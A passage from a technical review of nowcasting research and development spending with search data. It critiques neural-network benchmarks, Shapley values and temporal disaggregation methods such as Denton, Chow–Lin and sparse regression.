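$$\phi_j=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big],$$

where the sum runs over every group $S$ of the other inputs, $|S|$ is the size of the group, and $v(S)$ is the estimate when only the inputs in $S$ are known. In a linear model this reduces to the input's coefficient times its distance from its average. With 266 inputs there are more combinations than a computer could ever try, so Aboutorabi uses an approximation called Kernel SHAP, with 40 representative data points, five for each country.

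Shapley values help show which inputs a network relies on. Woloszko found that a high volume of searches about unemployment strongly lowers the tracker's estimate, while a low volume has almost no effect. This is plausible, and an estimate that rose with unemployment searches would be a reason to doubt the model. Eleven of the 33 topics were among the most important variables, although categories outnumber topics by more than six to one.

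The contributions to the tracker's estimates describe the model, and Woloszko warns that they do not show the make-up of GDP. Consumption has a large share partly because people search for things they buy, and industry has a small one partly because searches are a poor guide to factory activity.

Shapley values are even harder to interpret when inputs are correlated. If the index for "Technology" always equals the index for "Patents", a network that uses only one of them can produce the same estimates as a network that uses both equally, but the two networks will have very different Shapley values. Aboutorabi finds that many search inputs each contribute a little and concludes that spending depends on a wide range of signals. But the same pattern would appear if the 171 past averages shared one slow trend and the network spread its weights across them.

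The calculation can also use impossible combinations of inputs, because it measures what happens when an input is unknown by replacing it with values from other data points. A Swiss row can then contain American research spending, and the training data has no examples from which the network could learn what to estimate for such a row.

### Alternatives to a large network

A mixed-frequency regression avoids the repeated rows by using one row per year, with the twelve monthly values of each search side by side. The usual version, called MIDAS (mixed data sampling), is

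$$y_t=a+\beta\sum_{k=1}^{12}w_k\,x_{t,k}+e_t,\qquad w_k=\frac{e^{\theta k}}{\sum_{l=1}^{12}e^{\theta l}},$$

where $x_{t,k}$ is the index in month $k$ of year $t$. The single number $\theta$ determines all twelve weights. If it is 0, every month counts equally, and if it is 0.1, December counts three times as much as January. The unrestricted version gives each month its own coefficient. With 57 topics that would mean 684 coefficients, far too many for 111 totals, while the restricted version needs 114. Either way, the researcher would have to choose fewer topics or penalise large coefficients.

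*Nowcasting from cross-sectionally dependent panels* (Fosten, 2023) applies the unrestricted version to several countries at once. The method allows errors to be related across countries and data to end on different dates in each. It can estimate separate coefficients for each country or one shared set, so a researcher can test whether pooling the countries helps.

Recurrent networks process months in order and carry a summary of the earlier ones forward. Tenorio, Alpiste and colleagues (2025), in *An Artificial Trend Index for Private Consumption Using Google Trends*, trained both recurrent and feed-forward networks for Peru on 214 months of data, from January 2007 to October 2024. Their consumption series was available monthly, but research spending is a yearly figure, so a recurrent network would have to learn the effect of twelve months of searches from a single total.

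Holtemöller and Kozyrev (2024), in *Forecasting Economic Activity Using a Neural Network in Uncertain Times*, forecast German GDP growth with a much simpler network that has only two settings, the number of past quarters to compare and the degree of smoothing. The network finds past stretches similar to the latest one and averages the growth that followed them, giving more weight to closer matches. Holtemöller and Kozyrev choose the smoothing with the most recent observations, which keeps the validation data in time order.

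A forecast that averages past values can never exceed the highest of them, so it falls short when totals keep rising. If spending was 600, 630 and 660, it cannot reach 690. Holtemöller and Kozyrev solve this by subtracting each stretch's average before comparing it with the others, then adding the latest average back. A ReLU network can exceed past values, but outside their range it continues along straight lines that have not been tested against data. Training it on growth rates instead of levels would reduce the problem.

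The most informative comparison for Aboutorabi's network would be a penalised linear model, such as ridge regression. The study instead uses ordinary regression, which is a weak baseline when there are many inputs. In AGT, the 171 search averages outnumber the 111 totals, so ordinary regression can fit the training data perfectly in infinitely many ways, most of them useless for prediction. A ridge model with the same inputs would show whether the network does better because it can model curves and interactions, or only because its training limits the weights. For the tracker, Woloszko tried an elastic net, which combines the ridge and LASSO penalties, and found that many searches each carried a little information. Two methods based on decision trees, run with standard settings, did worse than the network.

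## Testing the yearly estimate against simple forecasts

Aboutorabi compares the network only with ordinary regression, using the same seven sets of inputs, and the network generally does better. The exception is LagRD, the set with past spending but no searches or economic variables, where the two methods do about equally well. The network trained on AGT, which contains the past three years' search averages and no spending data, has the lowest average RMSE and MAPE of all.

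Ordinary regression did worst on AGT and MGT, the two sets without past spending, and about equally well on the other five. Aboutorabi explains that past spending has the largest coefficients and dominates the regression's estimates. The network's largest improvement was therefore over a regression that had to estimate eight countries' spending from search averages. Its improvement over the regression on past spending alone is more informative, but that regression is not a strong benchmark either, because it pools all countries in billions of dollars and the largest spenders determine its coefficients. If American spending grows by 5% a year and Swiss spending by 2%, the regression will predict close to American growth for Switzerland. A forecast that repeats each country's own growth rate avoids this.

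The regression's poor result on AGT also suggests that the test years were missing from Aboutorabi's training data. AGT has more search averages than there are yearly totals, so the regression could have reproduced the test totals almost exactly if rows from the same country and year had been in both the training and the test data. Instead, its errors were among the largest. Aboutorabi does not say whether the test years came after the training years, as they would in a real forecast.

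Aboutorabi warns against relying on AGT alone. With so few yearly totals and so many inputs, many different networks fit the training data equally well but can give widely different estimates for new data. AGT's percentage errors also vary more than those of AGTwRD, which adds past spending. Aboutorabi takes AGT's low test error as a sign of overfitting, but an overfitted model normally does well on the training data and badly on new data. A low test error would be suspicious only if the test data closely resembled the training data, or if the best of seven sets did well partly by luck.

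MGT adds the current year's searches to AGT's inputs, but its errors were higher, so this comparison gives no evidence that up-to-date searches improved the estimate. The searches may still contain useful information that the network could not learn to use from about a hundred totals.

### Knowing only the country and the year

A network that isn't given past spending can still get close to the right total if its other inputs identify the country and the approximate year. The country code indicates the country's size, and search averages that drift in one direction indicate the year. The network can then learn that spending rises over time, even if the searches have nothing to do with research.

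The table below shows how well a time trend alone can predict the American totals. The last column comes from a straight line through all earlier totals since 2019, extended by one year. The other two columns use the simple rules of repeating last year's value and repeating last year's growth.

| Year | Last year's value | Last year's growth repeated | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9.2% | 2.2% | 2.7% |
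| 2022 | 11.6% | 2.6% | 5.0% |
| 2023 | 4.8% | 7.6% | 1.7% |
| Average | 8.5% | 4.1% | 3.2% |

The line has the lowest average error, although it uses only dates and past totals. Three years are too few to rank the methods, and all three columns assume that the forecaster has the previous year's total. But a network given a country code and search data that drift over time could match the line without learning anything from what people searched for.

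This problem is hard to see in plots that pool countries. Suppose four countries spend 20, 100, 500 and 700, and a model estimates 22, 90, 550 and 630. Every estimate is 10% off, which is more than a normal year's growth, yet the correlation between estimates and true values is 0.99. Aboutorabi plots true against estimated spending for all eight countries together and describes the estimates as fairly consistent across them. The separate plots for each country are more useful, and some of them contain outliers.

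### The missing benchmarks

Three simple tests would show much more about the network than the comparison with ordinary regression:

1. **Last year's value.** If the network cannot beat it, the network has not even learned that spending usually rises.
2. **Last year's growth, country by country.** This rule already captures most of a steady trend, so a network that beats it must have learned something about when growth speeds up or slows down.
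3. **The calendar year in place of all searches.** This would show whether the searches worked mainly as a clock.

The first two rules need to be tested using only the totals available at the time of a real forecast. In January 2026 the newest OECD total was for 2023, so an estimate for 2025 based on past totals would have had to use one from two years earlier. A model that doesn't use past spending as an input has an advantage in that situation, but a test that always supplies last year's total would not show it.

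The OECD's dashboard of company accounts and, for the United States, the NCSES estimate based on planned spending would be tougher benchmarks still.

A test also needs enough years. Eight countries and three test years give at most 24 forecast errors, but a global event can affect all eight countries at once, so in the worst case the test has only three independent observations. A model no better than the benchmark, with an even chance of beating it each year, would then beat it in all three years one time in eight.

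### How the OECD tracker did

Woloszko tested the OECD Weekly Tracker against a more demanding rival, an *autoregressive model*, which predicts a series from its own past values. For GDP growth $g_t$, measured against the same quarter of the previous year, the model is

$$g_t=a+b_1g_{t-1}+b_2g_{t-2}+b_3g_{t-3}+b_4g_{t-4}+e_t.$$

Each test estimate used searches up to the end of the quarter, three to seven weeks before the official GDP figure was published. From late 2006 to mid-2020, the tracker's RMSE was 17% lower than the autoregressive model's in the median country. For the G7 countries, it was 26% lower.

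The tracker had a smaller error than the autoregressive model in 32 of the 43 countries that Woloszko lists. The ratio of the tracker's error to the model's ranged from 0.39 in Poland to 1.34 in Russia. The next table shows the seven countries that are also in Aboutorabi's study. Its last column is the tracker's error divided by the standard deviation of GDP growth, so a value of 1 is what a forecaster would get by always guessing the country's average growth.

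| Country | Error relative to autoregressive model | Error relative to guessing the average |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Japan | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Germany | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Canada | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| United Kingdom | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Switzerland | 1.18 | 0.88 |
| South Korea | 1.21 | 1.13 |

Switzerland and South Korea are two of the weakest cases, perhaps partly because of sampling noise in Switzerland and competition from Naver in South Korea. Both problems would also affect estimates of research spending. An estimate would be especially useful for Switzerland, which publishes its research total only every two years, but search data predicted Swiss GDP less accurately than past GDP did.

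The long-run averages also depend on the slump of 2020, when both models made very large errors. The test covers about 48 quarters. By a rough calculation from Woloszko's figures, the two quarters of 2020 account for about 75% of the tracker's squared error in the United Kingdom and about 90% of the autoregressive model's. In the remaining British quarters, the autoregressive model seems to have been more accurate. The American result barely changes without 2020, and the tracker's error is still only about half as large as the autoregressive model's.

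Woloszko also reports that the tracker does not, on average, beat models based on standard indicators once those indicators are published. Search data arrive within five days of the month's end, while industrial production takes 30 to 55 days and retail sales eight to ten weeks, so the tracker's advantage is mostly speed. For research spending, the equivalent indicators are company accounts, surveys of planned spending and GDP for the year being estimated. Aboutorabi's network uses none of them.

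### Growth in the technology sector

As with research spending, figures for the information and communication technology (ICT) sector that can be compared across countries come out late, by three to four years. Umana Dajud used searches to estimate the yearly growth, adjusted for inflation, of this sector, which covers electronics manufacturing, telecommunications and computer services. Growth is harder to estimate than the level of research spending, which Aboutorabi estimated, because a model cannot predict growth well from a country's size and the year alone.

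The next table compares four models on the same training and test years as the earlier comparison of detrending methods. The errors are again RMSE in percentage points of growth. Gradient boosting builds a series of simple models, usually small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

| Model | Error, 2004–2017 | Error, 2018–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network on searches | 2.53 | 2.58 |
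| GDP growth first, then searches | 3.60 | 2.73 |
| Autoregressive model, one past year | 4.33 | 4.27 |
| Gradient boosting | 1.80 | 5.25 |

The network's error was 40% lower than the autoregressive model's, but that overstates its advantage because Umana Dajud chose the cleaning method, the type of model and the number of units by their errors on the same 2018–2019 data. The selected one-layer network had 750 units. Across the 22 sizes tested, the average error was 3.12, which is closer to what a forecaster could have expected without knowing the results. That average is still 27% below the autoregressive model's error, and all 22 networks had lower errors than that model.

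Most countries in the database had figures only up to 2018, so the test largely covers a single year. A shock common to all countries in that year could favour one model over another by chance. Umana Dajud then used the model to estimate growth up to 2023, a period that includes the pandemic. The paper has no official figures for that period to check the estimates against.

The study compares a linear with a non-linear model, a comparison missing for research spending. Umana Dajud replaced the ReLU function with one that leaves its input unchanged, which turns the network into a linear model. The linear model's error was 4.19, hardly better than the autoregressive model's, while the ReLU version's was 2.73. Umana Dajud also found almost no correlation between yearly search averages and the sector's growth. So if searches helped, they did so through thresholds and interactions, and a network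 with only a few hundred observations can easily find these by chance. A linear model with a penalty on large coefficients might also have done better.

The model in the table's second row first uses GDP growth to predict the sector's growth, then trains a network on searches to predict what is left over. Because this model did worse than searches alone, Umana Dajud concludes that search data remain useful even when other official data are available. But the errors differ by only 0.15, much less than the difference between two network sizes. The network that Umana Dajud finally adopted, with layers of 2,400 and 800 units, has an error of 2.73 in the paper's tables, the same as the two-step model. Comparing the two-step model with its first step alone would show how much searches improve on a prediction from GDP growth alone, but the paper does not report this comparison.

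### What searches add to other data

Most studies of GDP find that search data help early in a quarter and matter less as official data arrive. Kohns and Bhattacharjee found that search data improve estimates of US growth before the traditional indicators appear. Ferrara and Simoni found much the same for the euro area. Bantis and colleagues found gains about as large in Brazil as in the United States.

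*Online search behavior and consumer intent* (Heikkinen and Heimonen, 2025) is also favourable to search data. Heikkinen and Heimonen argue that people search before they spend, so searches should reveal their intentions. They used 181 search categories to estimate consumer confidence, private consumption and GDP. Searches about law and government tracked American consumer confidence, while searches about real estate and news helped with consumption. For GDP, accuracy varied between countries, with useful results in Finland and Japan, among others. But their tests of confidence and consumption examine how well searches predict on their own, not whether a forecaster who already has other data should add them.

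Gălățescu (2025), in *De la căutările online la prognoze macroeconomice*, compared forecasts of Romania's GDP from 99 standard indicators with forecasts from the same indicators plus 293 series of search data. The comparison covers nine quarters, from the end of 2020 to the end of 2022, with 14 forecasts for each quarter, made about every two weeks. It is a real-time test, since each forecast used only the data an analyst would have had on that date.

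Gălățescu's results only partly support the paper's conclusion that combining searches with standard indicators tends to give more accurate forecasts than either source alone. Adding searches to the indicators reduced the error on only 3 of the 14 forecast dates and increased it by about 4% on average across all of them. These figures are averaged over three types of penalised regression and measure error against an early official GDP figure. Forecasts from searches alone were much worse. From the end of the quarter's first month until the quarter's last day, adding the indicators to searches cut the error by 38% to 58%.

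Gălățescu estimated each model on only 20 quarters, so hundreds of search series could easily add more noise than information. A yearly research series has about as few observations. The nine test quarters also followed a pandemic, when the relationship between searches and GDP was unusually unstable.

### Early figures and revised figures

When Gălățescu compared the same forecasts with GDP as revised by April 2023, search data reduced the error on 8 of the 14 dates instead of 3. The average gain was still about zero. The timing fits the other studies, since search data helped on six of the first eight dates but only two of the last six, when most of the standard indicators were already out. A researcher should therefore decide in advance whether to predict the first published figure or the final one, because the choice can change whether search data look useful.

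Using revised data as inputs can make a forecast look more accurate than it would have been at the time. Suppose a statistical office first publishes a research total of 95 for 2021 and later raises it to 100 after finding firms that the survey had missed. The total for 2022 is eventually 104. A test with today's data starts from 100, so the rule "same as last year" misses by 4. A forecaster at the time would have started from 95 and missed by 9.

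Revised data improve the apparent accuracy of some models more than others. The autoregressive model in Woloszko's test uses past GDP directly, while the tracker uses it only for training, so the tracker might have compared somewhat better in real time. Revised indicators are usually more accurate than first releases, so a study that adds searches to them may understate how much searches would have helped at the time. Training a search model on corrections made later overstates the model's accuracy. Measuring the size of these effects requires saved vintages of the data.

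### Removing only the searches

A fair test of what a data source adds compares two models that differ only in whether they use that source. This is hard to arrange because adding search data can also change which years have complete data, how strongly the model penalises large coefficients and how long training lasts, and any of these can change the error.

Rafe and colleagues designed *SignalAudit-QD* to isolate the effect of the added data. Their study forecasts searches instead of using them as the input. It tests whether data on published AI patents improve forecasts of the next month's index for 20 searches about AI in the United States. For each forecast, they fitted one ridge regression with the patent data and one without, using the same training months, past index values, seasonal terms and penalty for both.

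The average absolute error over 2020–2023 was 3.150 index points without patents and 3.151 with them. Repeatedly resampling the errors in blocks of three consecutive months, because errors in neighbouring months are related, gave a 95% interval for the difference of −0.036 to +0.039. Patents might therefore have reduced the error by about 1% or increased it by about 1%. Repeating the last month's value gave an error of 2.953, lower than either regression.

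They then tried a regression that predicts the change from the last month's value. The results show why both models must use the same penalty.

| Forecast | Average absolute error |
|---|---|
| Last month's value | 2.953 |
| Regression without patents | 2.977 |
| Regression with patents, same penalty | 2.978 |
| Regression with patents, penalty chosen again | 2.948 |
| Regression without patents, that new penalty | 2.943 |

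The new penalty produced the whole 1% reduction in error between the second and fourth rows, which helped the regression beat the simplest forecast. Adding patents did not help, since the last row shows that the same regression does slightly better without them.

Rafe and colleagues also checked whether their test could detect a real effect. They added an artificial link between patents and searches to the data, at four strengths, and ran the test again. The test detected only the strongest link, in which a typical movement in patents shifted the search index by two points. A failure to find an effect is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

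Pairing the two models also reduces the effect of noise between downloads, which affects both models in nearly the same way and mostly cancels when one subtracts their errors. The downloads of April and August 2026 differed by 0.69 points per month on average, hundreds of times the difference between the models, but the estimated effect was 0.0012 with the first download and 0.0014 with the second.

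Aboutorabi's seven input sets include pairs that are close to a matched test. Macros and AllVar differ only in whether they include searches, and so do LagRD and AGTwRD. Aboutorabi reports that the networks with searches did better. But those networks also have more weights in the first layer, and early stopping may have ended their training at a different point. AGTwRD and MGTwRD would be the most useful pair for an early estimate, because they differ only in the current year's searches.

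A stricter version for research spending would take five steps:

1. Fix the test years and use only totals that were available before each forecast.
2. Choose the size of the network and the length of training without any searches, then keep both fixed.
3. Train the network with searches, then again with every search input set to a constant, so that the number of weights stays the same.
4. Repeat both with many random starts, and subtract the errors for each country and year.
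5. Add an artificial link between current searches and spending, and find out how strong it must be before the test detects it.

The random starts matter because the gain from adding search data may be small. If they cause an error of 3% in a single network, the difference between two averages of ten networks varies by about 1.3%, so a gain of one percentage point could be luck. Averaging a hundred networks would reduce that variation to about 0.4% and would take little computing time for a model this size. The shortage of test years is harder to fix, since each country adds at most one official total a year.

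## Dividing a yearly total over months by regression

An accurate yearly total does not show when in the year the money was spent. The 18 yearly totals from 2004 to 2021 put 18 constraints on 216 monthly values, so infinitely many monthly series fit them. To get a single series, a researcher must choose an indicator, such as a search index, and assume something about how spending moves from month to month.

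### The January jump

The simplest rule gives each month the same share of the year's spending as it has of the year's searches. Suppose spending is 120 in one year and 144 in the next, and the search index is flat in both years. The rule gives 10 for every month of the first year and 12 for every month of the second, so estimated spending jumps by 20% on 1 January. With a flat index, the American totals for 2021 and 2022 would produce a jump of 13%.

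A better indicator does not solve this problem, because any rule that divides each year separately multiplies the index by one factor through December and by another from January. This can easily mislead economists, since many tax changes also take effect on 1 January. A researcher studying a new research tax credit could find a large immediate response that came entirely from how they divided the totals.

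### Denton's method

Denton's method, published in 1971, avoids the jump by dividing all the years at once. In its most common form, it looks at the ratio of spending $y_t$ to the indicator $x_t$ and keeps that ratio as steady as possible from month to month. It minimises

$$\sum_{t=2}^{T}\left(\frac{y_t}{x_t}-\frac{y_{t-1}}{x_{t-1}}\right)^2$$

while requiring the months of each year to add up to the official total. In the example, spending now rises gradually from 9.5 in the first January to 12.5 in the last December, and the step between the two years shrinks from 2 to 0.25.

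Denton's original version had a term for the first month that assumed spending equalled the indicator just before the data began. Chen (2007), in *An Empirical Comparison of Methods for Temporal Distribution and Interpolation*, explains that this distorts the start of the series. The distortion can be large with a search index, whose scale is arbitrary. If the index is flat at 50 and the only yearly total is 120, the original version gives 41 for January and −7.6 for December. Later versions, including Denton–Cholette, leave the term out.

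Chen compared ten methods on 60 yearly series from the American national accounts, and a modified Denton method performed best. According to *An Empirical Review of Methods for Temporal Distribution and Interpolation* (Chen and Andrews, 2008), the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which produces those accounts, then adopted a variant of it. But Chen scored the methods largely on how well they preserved the indicator's movements, which Denton's method is designed to do, and did not measure how close the estimates came to true monthly or quarterly values.

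Preserving the indicator's movements makes sense if the indicator measures part of the target, as monthly retail sales measure part of consumption. It is risky with search data because Denton's method transfers the indicator's movements to the estimate even if the indicator and target are unrelated (Sax and Steiner 2013, *Temporal Disaggregation of Time Series*). If searches about patents double in May, estimated research spending roughly doubles too.

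### The Chow–Lin method

The economists Gregory Chow and An-loh Lin proposed in 1971 to let the yearly data determine how strongly the estimate should follow the indicator. Their method starts from a regression for the months, which nobody can fit directly because monthly spending is unknown:

$$y=X\beta+u,\qquad u_t=\rho\,u_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t.$$

Here $y$ is monthly spending, $X$ contains the monthly indicators and usually a constant, and $\beta$ contains the coefficients. The parameter $\rho$, which lies between −1 and 1, determines how strongly the error $u_t$ carries over from one month to the next.

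Adding up the months of each year turns this into a regression that can be fitted. The aggregation matrix $C$ does the adding. It has one row per year, with a 1 for each month of that year and 0 elsewhere. For two years of two months each, it would be

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying by $C$ gives $y_a=X_a\beta+u_a$, where $y_a=Cy$ holds the official totals and $X_a=CX$ the yearly sums of the indicators. If $V$ is the covariance matrix of the monthly errors, that of the yearly errors is $V_a=CVC'$. Generalised least squares, a regression that allows for related errors, then gives

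$$\hat\beta=(X_a'V_a^{-1}X_a)^{-1}X_a'V_a^{-1}y_a.$$

The last step applies these coefficients to the monthly indicators and distributes whatever the regression failed to explain:

$$\hat y=X\hat\beta+VC'V_a^{-1}\,(y_a-X_a\hat\beta).$$

Suppose the yearly data suggest that monthly spending is 5 plus 0.1 times the index. If the index is 50 in every month except May, when it is 80, the regression gives 10 for ordinary months and 13 for May. May's searches are 60% higher than in other months, but its estimated spending is only 30% higher. The estimates add up to 123 for the year, so if the official total is 129, the method still has to distribute the remaining 6 over the months. If the yearly data had shown no relation between searches and spending, the coefficient would be close to zero and the estimate for May would be about the same as for any other month.

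The method estimates the coefficient from differences between years and assumes that it also applies to differences between months. Sax and Steiner call this the critical assumption of regression-based methods. It is a case of the *frequency-neutral assumption*, that a relation fitted on yearly or quarterly data also holds for shorter periods.

This method can fail when the index has seasonal swings. If the index falls from 60 to 30 every summer, the same equation lowers spending from 11 to 8 a month, a 27% drop that the yearly totals give no evidence for. Researchers can avoid this by seasonally adjusting the indicator first. *From annual to quarterly data* (2026), which describes how Italy turns yearly figures on government pay into quarterly ones, does this to produce estimates free of seasonal swings. Such estimates don't show the real seasonal pattern of spending.

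Regression also works poorly in recessions. Jung (2025), in *Temporal Disaggregation of GDP*, shows that if the relation between the indicator and output differs between normal times and crises, ordinary regression estimates a weighted average of the two. Suppose a one-point fall in the indicator goes with a one-point fall in output in normal times and a two-point fall in crises. If one period in ten is a crisis, the estimated effect will be about 1.1. When the indicator drops by 5 points in a crisis, the regression gives a fall of 5.5 points instead of 10. Making the monthly estimates add up to the official total corrects the year as a whole, but not the timing within it.

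### How the error process shapes the months

The error process determines how the method distributes the part of each yearly total that the indicators do not explain. Chow–Lin assumes that errors fade over time. The Fernández method assumes a random walk, in which each month's error is the previous one plus a new shock, so errors never fade. Litterman's method keeps the random walk but lets the shocks carry over from month to month.

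The next table again uses the totals of 120 and 144, with a flat index. The regression therefore fits an average of 11 a month, leaving residuals of −12 for the first year and +12 for the second. All three columns add up to the official totals.

| Month | Chow–Lin, $\rho=0$ | Chow–Lin, $\rho=0.9$ | Fernández |
|---|---|---|---|
| January, year 1 | 10.00 | 9.82 | 9.51 |
| June, year 1 | 10.00 | 9.75 | 9.82 |
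| December, year 1 | 10.00 | 10.84 | 10.88 |
| January, year 2 | 12.00 | 11.16 | 11.12 |
| June, year 2 | 12.00 | 12.16 | 12.06 |
| December, year 2 | 12.00 | 12.18 | 12.49 |

With $\rho=0$, the method spreads each year's remainder evenly over its months, so the January jump returns. With a flat index, Fernández's method gives the same path as Denton's method without the extra term.

The differences grow after the last official total. If the estimates continue through a third year with the index still flat, Chow–Lin with $\rho=0.9$ falls back towards the average and reaches 11.33 by December, while Fernández stays at 12.49. For a series that usually grows, the Chow–Lin estimate would be badly wrong unless the indicators or a time trend accounted for the growth.

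Yearly data contain little information about $\rho$. Sax and Steiner divided yearly sales of the Swiss chemical and pharmaceutical industry into quarters, using exports as the indicator. Even with 36 yearly totals, their estimate of $\rho$ was negative, and the software replaced it with 0 by default. Some statisticians therefore fix the value in advance. Chen cites one recommendation of 0.9 for monthly series and another of 0.999.

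Choosing between Chow–Lin and Fernández is no easier. The usual advice is to use Chow–Lin if the yearly errors return to zero and Fernández if they have a unit root. Trinh (2019), in *Disaggregating the Chinese annual national accounts to quarterly series*, simulated data in which the errors returned to zero and checked how often a standard test detected this. When the quarterly errors were independent, the test succeeded 59% of the time with 15 yearly totals and 83% with 20. When $\rho$ was 0.5, it succeeded only 35% and 57% of the time. With 18 totals for research spending, the choice therefore rests mostly on assumption.

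### More topics than years

The classical method cannot use all 57 of Aboutorabi's search topics, because 18 yearly totals cannot determine 57 coefficients. The matrix $X_a'V_a^{-1}X_a$ then has no inverse, and infinitely many sets of coefficients reproduce the totals exactly but give different monthly estimates. Suppose the yearly averages of two topics always rise and fall together, but one topic peaks in May and the other in October. Yearly data cannot show which topic spending follows, so they cannot show whether spending peaks in May or October.

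An exact fit also leaves no remainder to distribute, so the error process no longer matters. In *tempdisagg*, a paper on a Python package for temporal disaggregation, Vera-Jaramillo (2025) notes that the estimate is then the same for every value of $\rho$. A perfect fit to the yearly totals is therefore a warning sign.

The method becomes unreliable well before the number of indicators reaches the number of totals. In Jung's out-of-sample tests on US GDP, Chow–Lin had an $R^2$ of 0.72 with the current values of the indicators. Adding their values from the two previous periods lowered it to −1.07, which is worse than always guessing the average. An elastic net, which penalises large coefficients, reached 0.87 with one previous period. Decision trees and a neural network did not consistently beat the linear methods in any of the four countries studied. Jung attributes this to the small number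 of quarters, between about 60 and 130, and a yearly series has far fewer observations.

Aboutorabi got around the problem by giving Chow–Lin only the six inputs with the largest Shapley values in the neural network. If the regression includes a constant, that still leaves seven coefficients to estimate from 18 yearly totals. The Chow–Lin estimates are also not independent of the network, because Aboutorabi used it to choose the inputs.

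### Adding a penalty

Mosley, Eckley and Gibberd (2021), in *Sparse Temporal Disaggregation*, combine Chow–Lin with the LASSO, so that the regression itself selects a few indicators. Their estimator is

$$\hat\beta=\arg\min_\beta\;\left\|V_a^{-1/2}(y_a-X_a\beta)\right\|^2+\lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|.$$

The first term is the one that Chow–Lin minimises, and the second is the LASSO penalty. The procedure has five steps:

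1. Choose a value of $\rho$ and transform the yearly data so that the errors are no longer related.
2. Start with a $\lambda$ so large that every coefficient is zero, then lower it, so that indicators enter the model one after another.
3. Refit each selection without the penalty, because the LASSO also shrinks the coefficients of relevant indicators.
4. Keep the selection with the lowest Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a good fit but adds $\log n$ for every indicator, where $n$ is the number of totals.
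5. Repeat this for other values of $\rho$ and keep the best result.

The criterion behaves erratically when the number of selected indicators approaches the number of totals, so Mosley and colleagues consider only selections smaller than half the number of totals. With 18 totals, the method can select at most eight of the 57 topics. *Disaggregating Time-Series with Many Indicators* (2023), which presents the accompanying software, uses simulated data in an example of similar size, with 17 totals and 100 indicators.

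Mosley and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 100 yearly totals, which they divided into quarters. Ten indicators had a true coefficient of 5 and the others had no effect. The table shows the results, averaged over 1,000 simulations, for $\rho=0.5$ and indicators that drift over time, as many search indices do.

| Indicators | Error in coefficients, Chow–Lin | Error in coefficients, sparse method | Useless indicators selected by the sparse method |
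|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.059 | 0.033 | 5.5 |
| 90 | 0.231 | 0.037 | 15.1 |
| 150 | Not possible | 0.034 | 14.7 |

The sparse method estimates the coefficients well, but with 90 or 150 drifting indicators it selects more useless indicators than there are real ones. This does little harm in the simulation, since the useless indicators get coefficients close to zero. But a researcher should not take the list of selected topics as evidence of what drives research spending.

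These simulations are also much easier than dividing research spending, partly because they have 100 totals instead of 18. In the version with indicators that don't drift, the ten real ones account for about 99% of the quarterly variation, and no search index is likely to follow research spending that closely. Mosley and colleagues say smaller samples and weaker effects make the task harder, though their method still beat Chow–Lin in further, unpublished simulations.

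The method also assumes that only a few indicators matter. Mosley and colleagues warn that it may do poorly if many indicators each contribute a little, and they suggest ridge regression for such cases. Aboutorabi believes research spending is one of these cases, because many search topics made small contributions to the network's estimates. By that reasoning, the sparse method is a poor choice for estimating research spending, although Aboutorabi uses it for comparison.

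The method can also select irrelevant indicators when they are closely correlated with relevant ones. In simulations designed to have such correlations, it selected 4.3 irrelevant indicators on average. Adding a second round, with a heavier penalty on indicators whose coefficients were small in the first, led to exactly the right set in 91% of simulations.

### Tests on series with known values

The best way to test a method of dividing totals is to take a series whose monthly or quarterly values are known, estimate those values from its totals and measure the error. Mosley and colleagues did this for British GDP, using quarterly totals from 2008 to mid-2020 and the monthly index that Britain's statistical office publishes. Their 97 indicators included business surveys, tax returns and traffic counts.

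| Method | Indicators available | Typical monthly error (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Chow–Lin | 10 | 1,056 |
| Sparse method | 10 | 985 |
| Sparse method | 97 | 750 |

British GDP was around £170 billion a month, so the errors are roughly 0.6% for Chow–Lin and 0.4% for the best sparse model, which selected 14 of the 97 indicators. But 67 of the 97 came from a business survey that the statistical office uses to calculate GDP. A quarterly total also covers only three months, compared with twelve for a yearly total.

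Trinh's test is closer to the problem of research spending because it starts from only 29 yearly totals, for 1992 to 2020. Trinh rebuilt quarterly US consumption using retail sales as the indicator, and net exports of goods and services using net exports of goods. The typical error was 2.7% of the series' standard deviation for consumption and 8.2% for net exports.

The figure for consumption is less impressive than it looks, because most of a growing series' standard deviation comes from its long-run growth, which the yearly totals already contain. If a series rose in a straight line for 29 years, splitting each total into four equal quarters would give an error of 3.3% of the standard deviation. But real consumption collapsed and recovered in 2020, which an even split would have missed, so retail sales probably improved the estimates more than this comparison suggests.

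Trinh also let the relation between indicator and target change at a date selected to best fit the yearly totals. This improved the yearly fit a lot but made the quarterly estimates worse.

| Series | Yearly error, no break | Yearly error, with break | Change in quarterly error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 9.5 | 6.2 | +77% |
| Net exports | 28.2 | 10.5 | +63% |

So a model that fits the yearly totals better can divide them less accurately. In Trinh's simulations, allowing for a break reduced the quarterly error by up to half when the data contained one, but raised it by up to 42% when they did not. For search data, a researcher knows when Google changed its methods and can correct the index at those dates instead of estimating a break date from the yearly totals.

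Using an indicator can also give worse monthly estimates than using none. If true spending is 10 in every month and the search index doubles in May, proportional division puts 18.5 in May and 9.2 in every other month, while an even split is exactly right. Monthly estimates should therefore be compared with an even split, just as yearly estimates are compared with last year's value. The prediction intervals that Vera-Jaramillo's package reports cannot replace this comparison, because they are calculated as if the regression were right and $\rho$ were known.

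Sax and Steiner also had the true quarterly figures for their Swiss sales series, and both Denton's method and Chow–Lin came close to them. They attribute this to exports being a good indicator of sales, and warn that a weaker indicator would give a worse estimate. Exports are part of sales, as retail sales are part of consumption. Searches about patents or research grants are not part of research spending, so these tests are weak evidence of how well such searches would divide a yearly spending total.

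A researcher could run the same kind of test with search data by adding up monthly American retail sales into 18 yearly totals and using 57 shopping search topics to divide those totals over months again. The estimates could then be compared with the actual monthly sales and with an even split. Shopping searches should be a better guide to retail sales than research searches are to research budgets. If the estimates were less accurate than an even split, there would be little reason to trust the method for research spending.

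## Dividing a yearly total over months with a neural network

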